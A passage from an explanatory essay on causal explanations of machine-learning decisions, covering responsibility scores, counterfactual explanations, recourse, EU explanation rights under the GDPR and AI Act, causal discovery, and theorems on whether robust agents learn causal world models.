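Holding other variables fixed matters when a decision has several steps. Suppose a bank checks debt only after an applicant passes the income check. An applicant with low income and high debt fails the income check, so the bank never checks the debt. With a higher income, the same applicant would have failed the debt check instead, so the simple test of changing only income again finds that income made no difference. But if we raise the income and hold fixed that the applicant did not fail a debt check, the refusal disappears.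 This identifies income rather than debt as the cause, which matches what happened.

Sander Beckers, and separately Hana Chockler and Halpern, applied these ideas to classifiers. A classifier can be treated as a causal model with two layers, the inputs and the output. If there are no causal links among the inputs, the definitions become much simpler. An input value is then part of a cause if changing it together with some set of other inputs, possibly empty, alters the output, but changing those other inputs alone does not.

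In this setting, an explanation is a minimal set of input values that keeps the original output when all other inputs have "neutral" values. This is weaker than a minimal sufficient reason, which must keep the output for every value of the other inputs. The explanation also depends on which values count as neutral. If "no" is neutral for the loan model, a form with only neutral values already leads to a refusal, so the explanation of any refusal is the empty set.

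Chockler and Halpern had earlier proposed a number to go with causes, called the degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before this one becomes decisive. An input that is not part of any cause has a responsibility of 0. An approved applicant's high income and low debt each have a responsibility of 1. For the applicant with neither, modest income and heavy debt each have a responsibility of 1/2, because one must change before the other becomes decisive. In the 20-input model, if an applicant has 12 "yes" inputs, each has a responsibility of 1/3.

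### A test where the right answer is known

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues used this number to test explanation tools on Boolean formulas, which combine true/false inputs with operators such as AND and OR. For a known formula, a computer can calculate every input's exact responsibility. The calculation is quick if each variable appears only once, but otherwise it requires going through the whole truth table, so the formulas had to be small.

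The researchers generated ten random formulas for each number of variables from three to ten. Some used only AND and OR, while others also used NOT and XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They trained a neural network on each formula until it made no errors. Every network had 12 inputs, so at least two were irrelevant. The tools had to explain the network's output for every combination of inputs.

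The test measured how far each tool's scores were from the correct responsibilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. One of the tools was the researchers' own B-ReX, which estimates responsibility by masking groups of inputs and then splitting up the groups that matter. These are the average divergences for formulas with ten variables:

| Tool | AND and OR only | With NOT and XOR |
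|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input × gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

B-ReX was closest for every size and both kinds of formula. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues think Shapley values did worse with XOR because XOR lets an input change the output in either direction, depending on the other inputs.

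B-ReX had an advantage because it was the only tool designed to estimate the quantity the test measured. For the approved loan applicant, income and debt each have a responsibility of 1, while their Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.15. Both measures are correct, but only the Shapley values reflect that low debt is more common than high income.

The researchers also repeated an older test with a different standard: how often a tool's highest-ranked inputs were exactly the relevant ones. B-ReX met this standard at least 98% of the time for simple AND, OR and XOR formulas. For a formula joining two XORs with AND, it did so 64% of the time, behind Saliency at 77% and DeepLift at 73%.

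All the tools in the comparison produce a score for each input, and the researchers tested which scores best match a causal standard. They did not test Anchors, LORE or any other method that produces rules, so their results don't show whether rules would match that standard better.

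## The case for counterfactuals and for choosing the form by the question

A sufficient rule such as "if the income is modest, refuse" guarantees a refusal but does not show what would have led to an approval. A counterfactual explanation shows this for a single case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant whom a lender refused at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted at £45,000.

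Fauvel and colleagues leave it unclear whether counterfactual explanations rank below causal rules. They write that the most valuable information comes with "causal and counterfactual rules", but they define their top grade by causal rules alone and give counterfactuals no grade of their own. Some researchers would rank counterfactuals first, while others say no form should come first, because people want explanations for different purposes.

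### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation can help an affected person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time without revealing the model's inner workings. Even the small neural network in their experiment has 941 weights, which would be of little use to a lay reader, and publishing a model can expose trade secrets or help people game it.

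To find a counterfactual, they choose the output they want, y′, and search for new inputs x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output is from y′, and d measures how far the new inputs are from the person's real ones, x. Raising λ forces the output closer to y′. The distance d is the sum of the changes to all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies in the data. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs.

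They tried this on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. The network would have predicted an average grade for this student if the exam score had been 33.5 and the race entry "white". With a distance that ignored the inputs' different scales, the counterfactual for the same student was a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and "white". A counterfactual therefore depends on the choice of distance, much as a Shapley value depends on the choice of comparison cases.

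The counterfactuals changed race for both black students in the sample and for none of the three white students. A counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction depends on it. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual without a change in race is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the inputs the decision depends on.

They give two reasons for not using a causal model of the world in their method. People checking their files for mistakes want to know what would happen if someone corrected one entry, and such a correction leaves the other entries alone. Accurate causal models are also hard to build and to explain to the public. The resulting counterfactual is about the model, and whether it is good advice depends on what else would change in the person's life if they acted on it.

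### High scores that leave the decision unchanged

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs. They first choose a replacement value for each input, such as its average. A set then explains a decision if:

- replacing all the inputs in the set changes the decision;
- replacing only some of them does not.

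They use this definition to argue against importance scores. One of their examples has three yes/no inputs, here called A, B and C, all of which are "yes" (1). The system calculates

score = A + B + 10AC + 10BC

and approves if the score is at least 1. With "no" (0) as the replacement value, the Shapley values for the score of 22 are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. C ranks highest, but it never affects the decision. If A or B is "yes", the score reaches 1 without C, and if both are "no", the score is 0 whatever C is.

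Scoring the decision instead of the number solves this problem, since C then gets 0. However, the same scores can also come from systems that work quite differently:

| The system approves if | Shapley values of A, B, C | Changes that reverse the approval | Shortest sufficient rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is "yes" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A and B together | "If A"; "if B" |
| A and B are both "yes" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A alone; B alone | "If A and B" |
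| only A, only B or all three are "yes" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A alone; B alone; C alone | "If A, B and C" |

In the last system, changing C alone reverses the approval, yet C scores 0 because it helps in two of the six possible orders and hurts in two others.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues' examples did not include the column of rules. The rules differ in all three rows, as the counterfactuals do, so these examples are a good argument against scores but not against causal rules.

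The researchers found the same problem in real loan data from LendingClub. They simulated a lender that refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 23%. SHAP ranked loan size first for all four refused applicants they compared. But one of these applicants had six counterfactual explanations and another had 15, and they shared only one, that the loan was too large.

For the applicant with 15, either a smaller loan or a higher income was enough for approval. If the lender lowered its risk limit by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both. SHAP, applied to only these two inputs, gave each a score of 0.5 under either limit.

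Fifteen explanations are too many for most people, and some are of little use. A man warned of a high risk of heart attack gains nothing from learning that a woman would not have received the warning. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore let users assign a penalty to changing each input, so that the search prefers changes with low penalties and can exclude impossible ones. The replacement values should also suit the person receiving the explanation. An average credit history may be a sensible comparison for an investor, but a 20-year-old student would learn more from a comparison with other student borrowers.

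### One way across the boundary, or a region on one side

A counterfactual gives one point on the other side of the model's decision boundary. A sufficient rule gives a whole region on this side, where the output stays the same. Consider an applicant whom the bank refused because of a modest income, and who has low debt. Each statement below fixes the model's output for some of the eight possible forms:

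| What someone knows | Outputs fixed | Models still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, but would have approved with a high income | 2 of 8 | 64 |
| If the income is modest, refuse | 4 of 8 | 16 |
| Both of these | 5 of 8 | 8 |
| If high income and low debt, and only then, approve | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The rule determines more of the model's outputs, but only the counterfactual shows the applicant a way to get approved. The counterfactual doesn't show whether other people with modest incomes are refused too. Neither explanation implies the other, but the complete rule in the last row gives both.

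Wachter and colleagues encounter this gap with a rule from MYCIN, an early medical expert system. The rule identifies a bacterium as probably *Neisseria* if it has a certain shape and a certain reaction to a stain. They restate it as a counterfactual, saying that the system would not confidently identify a sample without both features. But they add that the two statements are not equivalent, because the system might still identify such a sample as *Neisseria* for other reasons.

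The gap can be wider with numerical inputs. A lender that would approve an income of £45,000 might still reject one of £50,000, because a complex model may not always favour higher incomes. A rule that covers every income from £45,000 upwards guarantees approval at £50,000 too.

For yes/no inputs, the complete list of minimal counterfactuals for a decision contains the same information as the complete list of minimal sufficient rules. This is because a group of input values guarantees the output exactly when every set of changes that would reverse the output alters at least one of them. For example, if the only minimal way to reverse a loan applicant's refusal is to change both their modest income and their heavy debt, then either one alone guarantees the refusal. The choice between the two forms still matters because people usually receive only one or two items from either list.

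### When counterfactuals give causal understanding

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, examines whether a short list of counterfactuals is enough for someone to understand what caused a model's output. Baron uses Woodward's definition, under which an input is a cause if some intervention on it changes the output while the other inputs stay fixed. If the output changes only when several inputs change together, Baron treats the group as a single variable and each input in it as part of a cause.

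Baron argues that, by this standard, counterfactuals always provide some causal information, because each describes a change to the inputs that changes the output. This information may be incomplete, because most methods report only the nearest changes and omit causes that would need a larger change to alter the output.

Baron illustrates the danger with Alex, who suspects that a lender refused him because of his race. A dishonest lender could choose a distance measure that counts any change of race as larger than any change of income, savings or debt. The nearest counterfactuals would then leave out race, even if changing it alone would have reversed the decision. An honest lender could also omit race by reporting only changes that applicants can make. Counterfactuals chosen to advise applicants on what to do next can therefore leave out evidence they need for an appeal.

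Counterfactuals can include features that the model ignores, so Baron's claim that they always identify genuine causes needs a qualification. The model approves our refused applicant if both the income and the postcode change, so Baron's definition makes the postcode part of a cause, although the model ignores it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues avoid this by excluding any set of changes that would still reverse the decision if one of them were dropped. Searching for the nearest change usually avoids it too, because leaving the postcode alone makes the change smaller.

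Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first would be guaranteed to contain every cause and part of a cause, and people could search it for inputs such as race. The second would contain practical changes. Baron leaves open whether it is feasible to compute the first list, since the inputs form so many groups and each group may have many possible values. With yes/no inputs, a complete list without superfluous members would also determine all the minimal sufficient rules, so anyone who gained full causal understanding from counterfactuals would also have the content of the rules.

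### Different explanations for different uses

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that no type of explanation has priority over the others. Yao distinguishes four:

- **Diagnostic:** what in the model produced this output? Heatmaps, LIME and Shapley values belong here.
- **Expectation:** how does the model behave in general? Interpretable models and robustness guarantees help to answer this.
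- **Explication:** can the person receiving this output understand it? This depends on things like interface design and "what-if" tools.
- **Role:** does the model belong in this social setting? The answer involves human review, regulation and plans for when things go wrong.

An answer to one of these questions cannot replace an answer to another. Yao compares this to an incorrect prescription, where confirming that a doctor wrote it does not show whether the doctor made a mistake or used a faulty instrument. But the types of explanation can depend on each other. For example, an easily understood explanation will mislead people if the diagnosis behind it is wrong.

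The right form of explanation also depends on the audience. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, consider simplified models useful for teaching trained professionals to predict a complex system's decisions and how it might break. A refused applicant may see only one explanation, so they have less chance than a professional to learn where the simplified model fails.

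Four common uses suggest different forms:

| Use | Question | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | When does the model go wrong, and which inputs are responsible? | Sufficient rules or a surrogate, then tests on altered inputs |
| Appeal | Did anything improper contribute to this decision? | A complete list of causes |
| Recourse | What could this person change to get a different decision? | Counterfactuals that change only what the person can change |
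| Science | Which variables might have an effect in the world? | Scores that are true to the data, then experiments |

An engineer debugging the classifier that relied on snow needs to know about a whole class of pictures, so a rule is more useful than the smallest edit to one picture. Biologists looking for genes that affect a drug response may prefer conditional Shapley values, which also credit correlated genes. Neither a rule nor conditional Shapley values would help an applicant who wants to know how much more income to declare.

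A defender of causal rules can reply that all four uses involve causal questions. The engineer wants to know what produces the error, the appellant what contributed to the decision, the borrower what would change the decision, and the biologist what affects the patient. Yao's own theory supports this reply, since it also starts from Woodward's account of causes and treats explanations as ways to identify where someone could intervene.

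The reply is largely right about these uses, but it supports including causal content, not using the if-then form. A counterfactual about a single loan also has causal content, and the borrower can do more with it than with a rule for refusals. The reply also doesn't apply to every purpose. Someone who only wants to guess the bank's decisions about its usual applicants could do fairly well with the pattern "postcode and low debt", which goes with approval 90% of the time. Whether a bank should let a model make such decisions, one of Yao's role questions, depends partly on values.

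### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. When a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, Article 22 gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

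Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Fauvel and colleagues assumed that it did, but Wachter and colleagues argued that it did not, because the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, a non-binding introductory passage. They proposed that companies should offer counterfactuals anyway.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". A mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. An Austrian court had already found this insufficient because it did not let her understand how the agency had reached the score. The information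 she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

Dun & Bradstreet supplied only the score, and the phone company made the decision. But the law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under a 2023 ruling by the same court, calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Showing how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. Simply handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

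The remark about different data describes a counterfactual, but the court does not require one, and a counterfactual probably would not always be enough. According to the judgment, the right exists mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision, and Alex's case shows that the nearest counterfactual can leave out the input someone needs to contest. The words "actually applied" also make relying on a surrogate risky.

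A good answer to the invented bank's applicant with low debt and a modest income would combine a rule and a counterfactual. The bank would explain that its model approves only people with a high income and low debt, that it refused this application because of the income, and that it would have approved the application if the income had been high.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It does not specify whether the explanation should use rules,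 scores or counterfactuals.

The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the requirements for high-risk systems. The postponed requirements for systems in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that Annex III includes systems for credit assessment.

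The right in Article 86 appears to apply already, because the amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not postpone it. However, the timetable postpones most of Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether a refused borrower could rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The GDPR already gives that borrower a right to an explanation if the decision was fully automated.

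## Whether a rule describes the model or the world

European law requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, and a model-level rule can do that. But a refused applicant often wants to know what to change in their life, and a doctor often wants to know what helps patients. Answering these questions takes a world-level rule, which can be false even when a model-level rule with the same wording is true.

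### Three answers about the postcode

Of the 500 applicants who live outside the postcode, the bank's model approves 40, or 8%. How many would it approve if they had the postcode? The loan data are consistent with three answers:

| What changes | High earners among the 500 | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk enters the postcode on their forms | 10%, as before | 40 (8%) |
| They move there, and living there raises incomes | 90%, like current residents | 360 (72%) |
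| They move there, but family wealth determines both where people live and what they earn | 10%, as before | 40 (8%) |

The clerk's answer follows directly from the formula. The other two answers depend on why high earners live there, which cannot be determined from the records. Causal Shapley values for the postcode also depended on this reason.

*CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) describes a case where the difference matters to a lender. The lender's policy forbids using an applicant's precise location, so its engineers remove location from a model that predicts default. Importance scores for location then fall to zero, but the model still uses commute distance, which depends on location, so an applicant who moves house gets a different prediction. Income also correlates with location, but only because of a common cause, so moving doesn't change income.

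The testing tool changes the forbidden feature, recalculates the features it affects, and runs the model again. On two standard benchmarks, it correctly identified which of two models retained more of the forbidden feature's influence 92% to 93% of the time, compared with at most 71% for existing checks. Tests that changed only the feature's own entry missed the influence in every model where it survived solely through other features. The user must supply a causal graph, although a rough one was enough on census data.

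### From approval to repayment

None of the three answers is about repayment. Suppose 90% of high earners repay their loans and 60% of other borrowers do. Higher pay may enable people to repay, in which case a raise would prevent some defaults, or careful habits may lead both to better jobs and to prompt repayment, in which case a raise might prevent none. The bank's model would approve the same people either way, so no model-level rule can show whether higher income makes people repay.

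A model that predicts the real outcome has the same problem. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes an algorithm that learned rules from the records of pneumonia patients. It found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was because the hospital's policy was to send them straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. The rule "If the patient has asthma, predict a lower risk" described the model correctly, but a hospital that took it as a reason to send asthmatic patients home would endanger them.

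Some researchers who extract rules now warn readers not to treat them as causal. In *An Explainable Hybrid Machine Learning Approach Based on MPSO-XGBoost*, Barut, Demirol and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,645 observations from almond orchards to predict whether pest density would be low, medium or high. The model was right about 80% of the time. One of the rules they extracted predicts high density if the tree is at least eight years old and the date is between days 143 and 174 of the year. The rule has an accuracy of 89%, but they describe such rules as "predictive associations" rather than causal relationships. The rule therefore does not show that replacing old trees would reduce the pests.

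Another of their rules, with an accuracy of 60%, includes a condition on the day of the week. Insect behavior presumably doesn't follow a weekly cycle, so this condition may reflect when people collected the data.

### When a model's behaviour reveals effects in the world

Zhao and Hastie give conditions under which we can learn about the world by changing a model's inputs. They start with a popular chart, the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output changes as we overwrite one input with different values. Each point is the marginal average used for marginal Shapley values. If g is the model, S the input we set to x and C the remaining inputs, it is

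E[g(x, X_C)]

This has the same form as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a formula for calculating the effect of an intervention from ordinary records:

E[Y | do(X_S = x)] = E[ E[Y | X_S = x, X_C] ]

The inner average on the right is the expected outcome for cases with particular input values, which is what a good predictive model estimates. The outer average runs over the values of the other inputs in the whole population. The chart therefore shows a real causal effect if the model is accurate and the other inputs meet two conditions:

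- None of them is an effect of the input we change.
- Together they block every "back-door path", meaning every route through which a common cause could link that input to the outcome.

Checking these conditions requires a causal graph, and blocking the paths requires measurements of the confounders. The postcode chart for the bank's model is flat at 40%. If family wealth determines both postcode and income, the income entry blocks the back-door path to approval, and the flat line correctly shows that moving has no effect on approval. If living in the postcode raises incomes, income is an effect of the postcode, which violates the first condition. The flat line then shows the postcode's direct effect, which is zero, but not its total effect of 64 percentage points.

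The two effects can have opposite signs. Zhao and Hastie trained a model to predict house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Prices were generally higher farther from the main employment centres. But when they varied only an area's distance from the centres, the predicted price was higher closer in. They suggest that people will pay to live near work, but that inner areas have drawbacks, such as more crime. A buyer comparing two otherwise similar areas and a planner asking how location affects prices overall would need different answers.

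Accuracy alone does not guarantee a reliable answer. In data on 398 car models, three algorithms disagreed about whether slower acceleration goes with better or worse fuel economy when the other inputs are held fixed. Zhao and Hastie conclude that these charts can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, avoid the need for a complete causal graph by asking only about the model. Their "explanatory causal effect" is the change in the predicted outcome when one input changes and all the others stay fixed:

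P(y | do(Xᵢ = 1), do(X′ = x′)) − P(y | do(Xᵢ = 0), do(X′ = x′))

Here y is a positive prediction and X′ stands for all the other inputs. The effect of income on approval is 1 for a loan applicant with low debt and 0 for one with heavy debt, and it averages 0.8 over all applicants. The postcode's effect is always 0, whichever account of the neighbourhood is true.

Li and colleagues estimate these effects from a table of inputs and predictions. A prediction has no effect on the inputs, so they only have to find the inputs directly linked to it, and can ignore which inputs cause which others. They assume there are no hidden common causes, which is reasonable if the table contains everything the model uses.

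Causal rules that explain a model's predictions are easy to misread as facts about the world. In census records from 1994, being married had the largest average effect on a model's predictions of high income, at 0.38. Li and colleagues comment that marriage indicates a stable job and a good salary, which may be true of the population. But the effect on the predictions does not mean that getting married raises anyone's pay.

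The assumption about hidden causes is harder to defend when an explanation uses concepts instead of raw inputs. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, object to explaining image classifiers in terms of pixels and use features that people can interpret. For a bird classifier, such a feature might be wing colour. But wing colour can correlate with the photograph's background, and the classifier may be responding to the background. It is also harder to change only a wing's colour than to change a single pixel.

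### Recourse: acting on an explanation

A counterfactual explanation changes entries in an application. To make those changes honestly, an applicant who wants recourse, or a way to get a better decision, has to do something such as change jobs, which may alter several entries at once. Karimi and co-authors therefore argued in 2020 and 2021 that recourse should take causal relationships into account.

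Causal recourse looks for the cheapest action that leads to approval after its side effects:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(xₐ) = approve

Here xₐ is what the person's inputs would be after action a. Calculating it takes the usual three steps for a counterfactual.

Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom income + 2 × savings is at least 60, in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 10 scores 50. According to the model alone, an income of 40 would be enough. Whether this is good advice depends on what happens to the applicant's savings:

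| When income rises, savings | Score at an income of 40 | Income needed |
|---|---|---|
| stay the same | 60 | 40 |
| rise by half of the extra income | 70 | 35 |
| fall by a quarter of the extra income | 55 | 50 |

In the middle case, an income of 35 would have been enough, so the applicant may turn down a suitable job while looking for a better-paid one. In the last case, the applicant finds a job that pays 40, as advised, and the lender refuses them again, which could happen if the job is in an expensive city.

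The original counterfactual is correct about the model in all three cases. It suits someone checking a file for errors, as Wachter and colleagues intended, but not someone deciding whether to move house. Even when recourse succeeds, the borrower may default if the action gets the loan approved without making the borrower better able to repay.

### Learning rules about the world directly

Researchers who want world-level rules can skip the trained model and learn from records of what actually happened. Causal rule mining starts with association rules and tries to remove those that are due to confounding. In *From Observational Studies to Causal Rule Mining* (2015), Jiuyong Li and colleagues, several of whom later proposed the explanatory causal effect, borrow a method from medical research. Applied to the rule "if high income, then repays", it works roughly like this:

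1. Choose other recorded variables that are related to repayment, such as age and debt.
2. Pair each high earner with someone who has a modest income but matches on those variables.
3. Count the pairs in which only the high earner repaid and the pairs in which only the other person did.
4. Keep the rule if the first count exceeds the second by more than chance would explain.

If only the high earner repaid in 60 pairs and only the other person repaid in 20, the ratio is 3 and the method keeps the rule. If the counts are 40 and 40, income makes no apparent difference among comparable people, and the method discards the rule. Pairs in which both or neither repaid do not affect the ratio.

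Matching can only remove confounding by recorded variables. If nobody measured careful habits, high earners may still repay more often because they tend to be more careful. Matching on too many variables also causes errors. If higher income leads to savings and savings help people repay, matching on savings hides part of the effect of income.

Other methods learn rules about how well a treatment works for different people. The economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens introduced one in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2016). It grows a decision tree that splits people into groups with different treatment effects:

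effect in group R = average outcome with treatment − average outcome without it, among members of R

The path to each group forms a rule. Searching many possible groups will turn up some large effects by chance, so Athey and Imbens use one part of the data to choose the groups and another to estimate the effects.

For example, a bank might offer debt counselling to borrowers chosen at random. Counselling might raise repayment from 70% to 85% among those with heavy debt and make no difference to the rest. The rule would be "if debt is heavy, counselling raises repayment by 15 percentage points". Random assignment makes this a sound causal claim about counselling but not about debt, because the if-part only describes who benefits. The rule is no evidence that giving someone heavy debt would make counselling work for them. Without random assignment, rules like this need the same assumptions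 about confounders as matching does.

### Why data rarely settle the causal graph

Recourse and back-door adjustment need a causal graph, and matching needs at least part of one. Causal discovery is the attempt to learn the graph from data. Many methods test which variables are independent of each other, both overall and among cases with the same values of other variables.

In the loan data, income and debt are independent among all 1,000 applicants but not among those refused, since anyone refused despite a high income must have heavy debt. This pattern arises when two separate causes produce a common effect, so a discovery algorithm would correctly draw arrows from income and debt to approval. It would also find that postcode is linked to income but has no separate link to approval. The algorithm could therefore recover the model's structure, but it could not determine whether the neighbourhood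 affects income or the reverse, which an applicant would need to know.

Karimi lists several obstacles to causal discovery. One is that different graphs can fit the data equally well. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C become independent once we know B. The same is true if both arrows point the other way, or if B causes both A and C.

Hidden confounders are also a problem, because an unrecorded variable such as family wealth can create a link that looks like a direct cause. Some algorithms allow for this, but they leave more of the graph undecided. Most algorithms also assume "faithfulness", which in causal discovery means that independence in the data reflects a real lack of connection. The assumption fails if two effects cancel out, as when living in an area raises people's pay but also raises their rent by enough to leave their savings unchanged.

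Even when the assumptions hold, sample size limits what we can learn about the causal graph. Three variables allow 25 different graphs without cycles, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about four billion billion. The tests also need many cases. To test whether two yes/no variables are independent given eight other such variables, we have to divide the data into 256 groups, so 1,000 applicants would give an average of about four per group.

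When causal discovery is used for explanation, it is hard to know whether the result is right. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, for example, analysed the records of 891 passengers on the *Titanic*. They ran a discovery algorithm on two versions of the data that encoded categories such as ticket class differently. They then merged the two graphs by keeping every link that appeared in at least one of them, although they call this majority voting. In the merged graph, which had 32 links, the main causes of survival were sex, ticket class and age.

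They checked this against a decision tree and against SHAP scores for another model, both of which also ranked those three variables highest. This agreement is weak support for a causal graph. Salgado and colleagues criticise SHAP for capturing associations, so agreement with it can't show that the arrows are causal. They acknowledge that they did not test the method on artificial data with a known correct graph. The graph also describes who survived the sinking, so even if it were correct, it would explain the disaster rather than a model's prediction.

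### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that seems to close the gap between model and world. The theorem implies that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, however its developers built or trained the agent.

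An agent's regret is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. The agent faces interventions that set a variable to a fixed value or transform it in a fixed way, such as adding 10, and random mixtures of these. If it has no regret under any of them, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its success. If it has a little regret, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links. The model's error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

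An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition. To succeed despite disturbances, an agent has to know how the immediate causes of success work. To cope with disturbances to those causes, it has to know what affects them, and so on back through the causal graph.

The proof recovers probabilities by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a lender gains £1 from each loan that is repaid and loses £4 from each default, so it lends only if the chance of repayment is above 80%. It knows nothing about an individual applicant except which interventions might have occurred. We want to find r, the share of applicants who would repay if everyone had a high income. We inform the lender that an intervention has given the applicant a high income with probability p, and has otherwise guaranteed repayment. The chance of repayment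 is then

p × r + (1 − p)

We raise p gradually from 0. If the lender stops lending when p reaches 0.5, the chance of repayment at that point must be 0.8, so r is 0.6. Here r is P(repay | do(income = high)), a fact about borrowers that we learned from the lender's decisions alone.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent does well under interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it cannot observe.
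- Its decisions do not affect the parts of the environment that determine its success.
- Some interventions change which decision is best.
- We know how to measure the agent's success.

It also has exceptions, but only for environments whose probabilities happen to be finely balanced.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) relax some of these assumptions in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, which extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot.

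Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace adaptation to interventions with success at goals that take many steps. They show how to recover the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent is at most δ for goals with up to n steps, the error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

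If an agent always does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, its decisions determine a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. But the decisions of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes put no useful limit on these probabilities.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that an agent needs to do well only on average across suitable tasks for its choices to reveal the approximate effects of its actions. In general, those choices don't reveal counterfactuals. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that receive no description of the task or environment and have to work it out from experience, so any knowledge they have of the world must be in their memory.

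Richens and Everitt's theorem covers classification, but an ordinary classifier does not meet the theorem's conditions. Developers usually test a classifier on cases similar to the training data, which gives no evidence that it would do well under interventions. Most classifiers also cannot adjust to a change in their environment. If a recession made high earners likely to default, the bank's model would keep approving them. The theorem assumes that some interventions change the best decision, so a fixed formula like the bank's cannot give the best decision under all of them.

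Training on more records would not solve this. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that predicts a label from features the label causes, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. To adapt to every intervention on the disease or the symptoms, the classifier would have to encode which one causes the other, and records of the two together generally can't be used to determine that. Richens and Everitt accept that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. So the theorem is better read as a limit on how robust a classifier trained only on past records can be than as evidence that such a classifier contains a causal model of the world.

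## Whether causal rules can be recovered by querying a model

Finding a model-level rule from outside looks easy, because anyone who can set a model's inputs and read its outputs can experiment on it freely, with no hidden confounders. They can also rerun the same case with different inputs, which is impossible with a patient who can be treated only once. The bank's model can receive only eight different forms, so eight queries show its output for each one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend querying a model directly once the question is precise.

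But the number of possible combinations doubles with each added yes/no input. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, and with 300 there are more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An outsider has to choose which combinations to test and infer the model's outputs for the rest.

### Why more ordinary data does not help

Real cases are the easiest inputs to obtain, but two features may always occur together in them. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, built a task where this happens. Each image shows three handwritten digits. The first selects the left one of the other two if it is small (0 to 4) and the right one if it is large (5 to 9). The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is large. In the training images, large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish,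 so a network could get every label right from colour alone.

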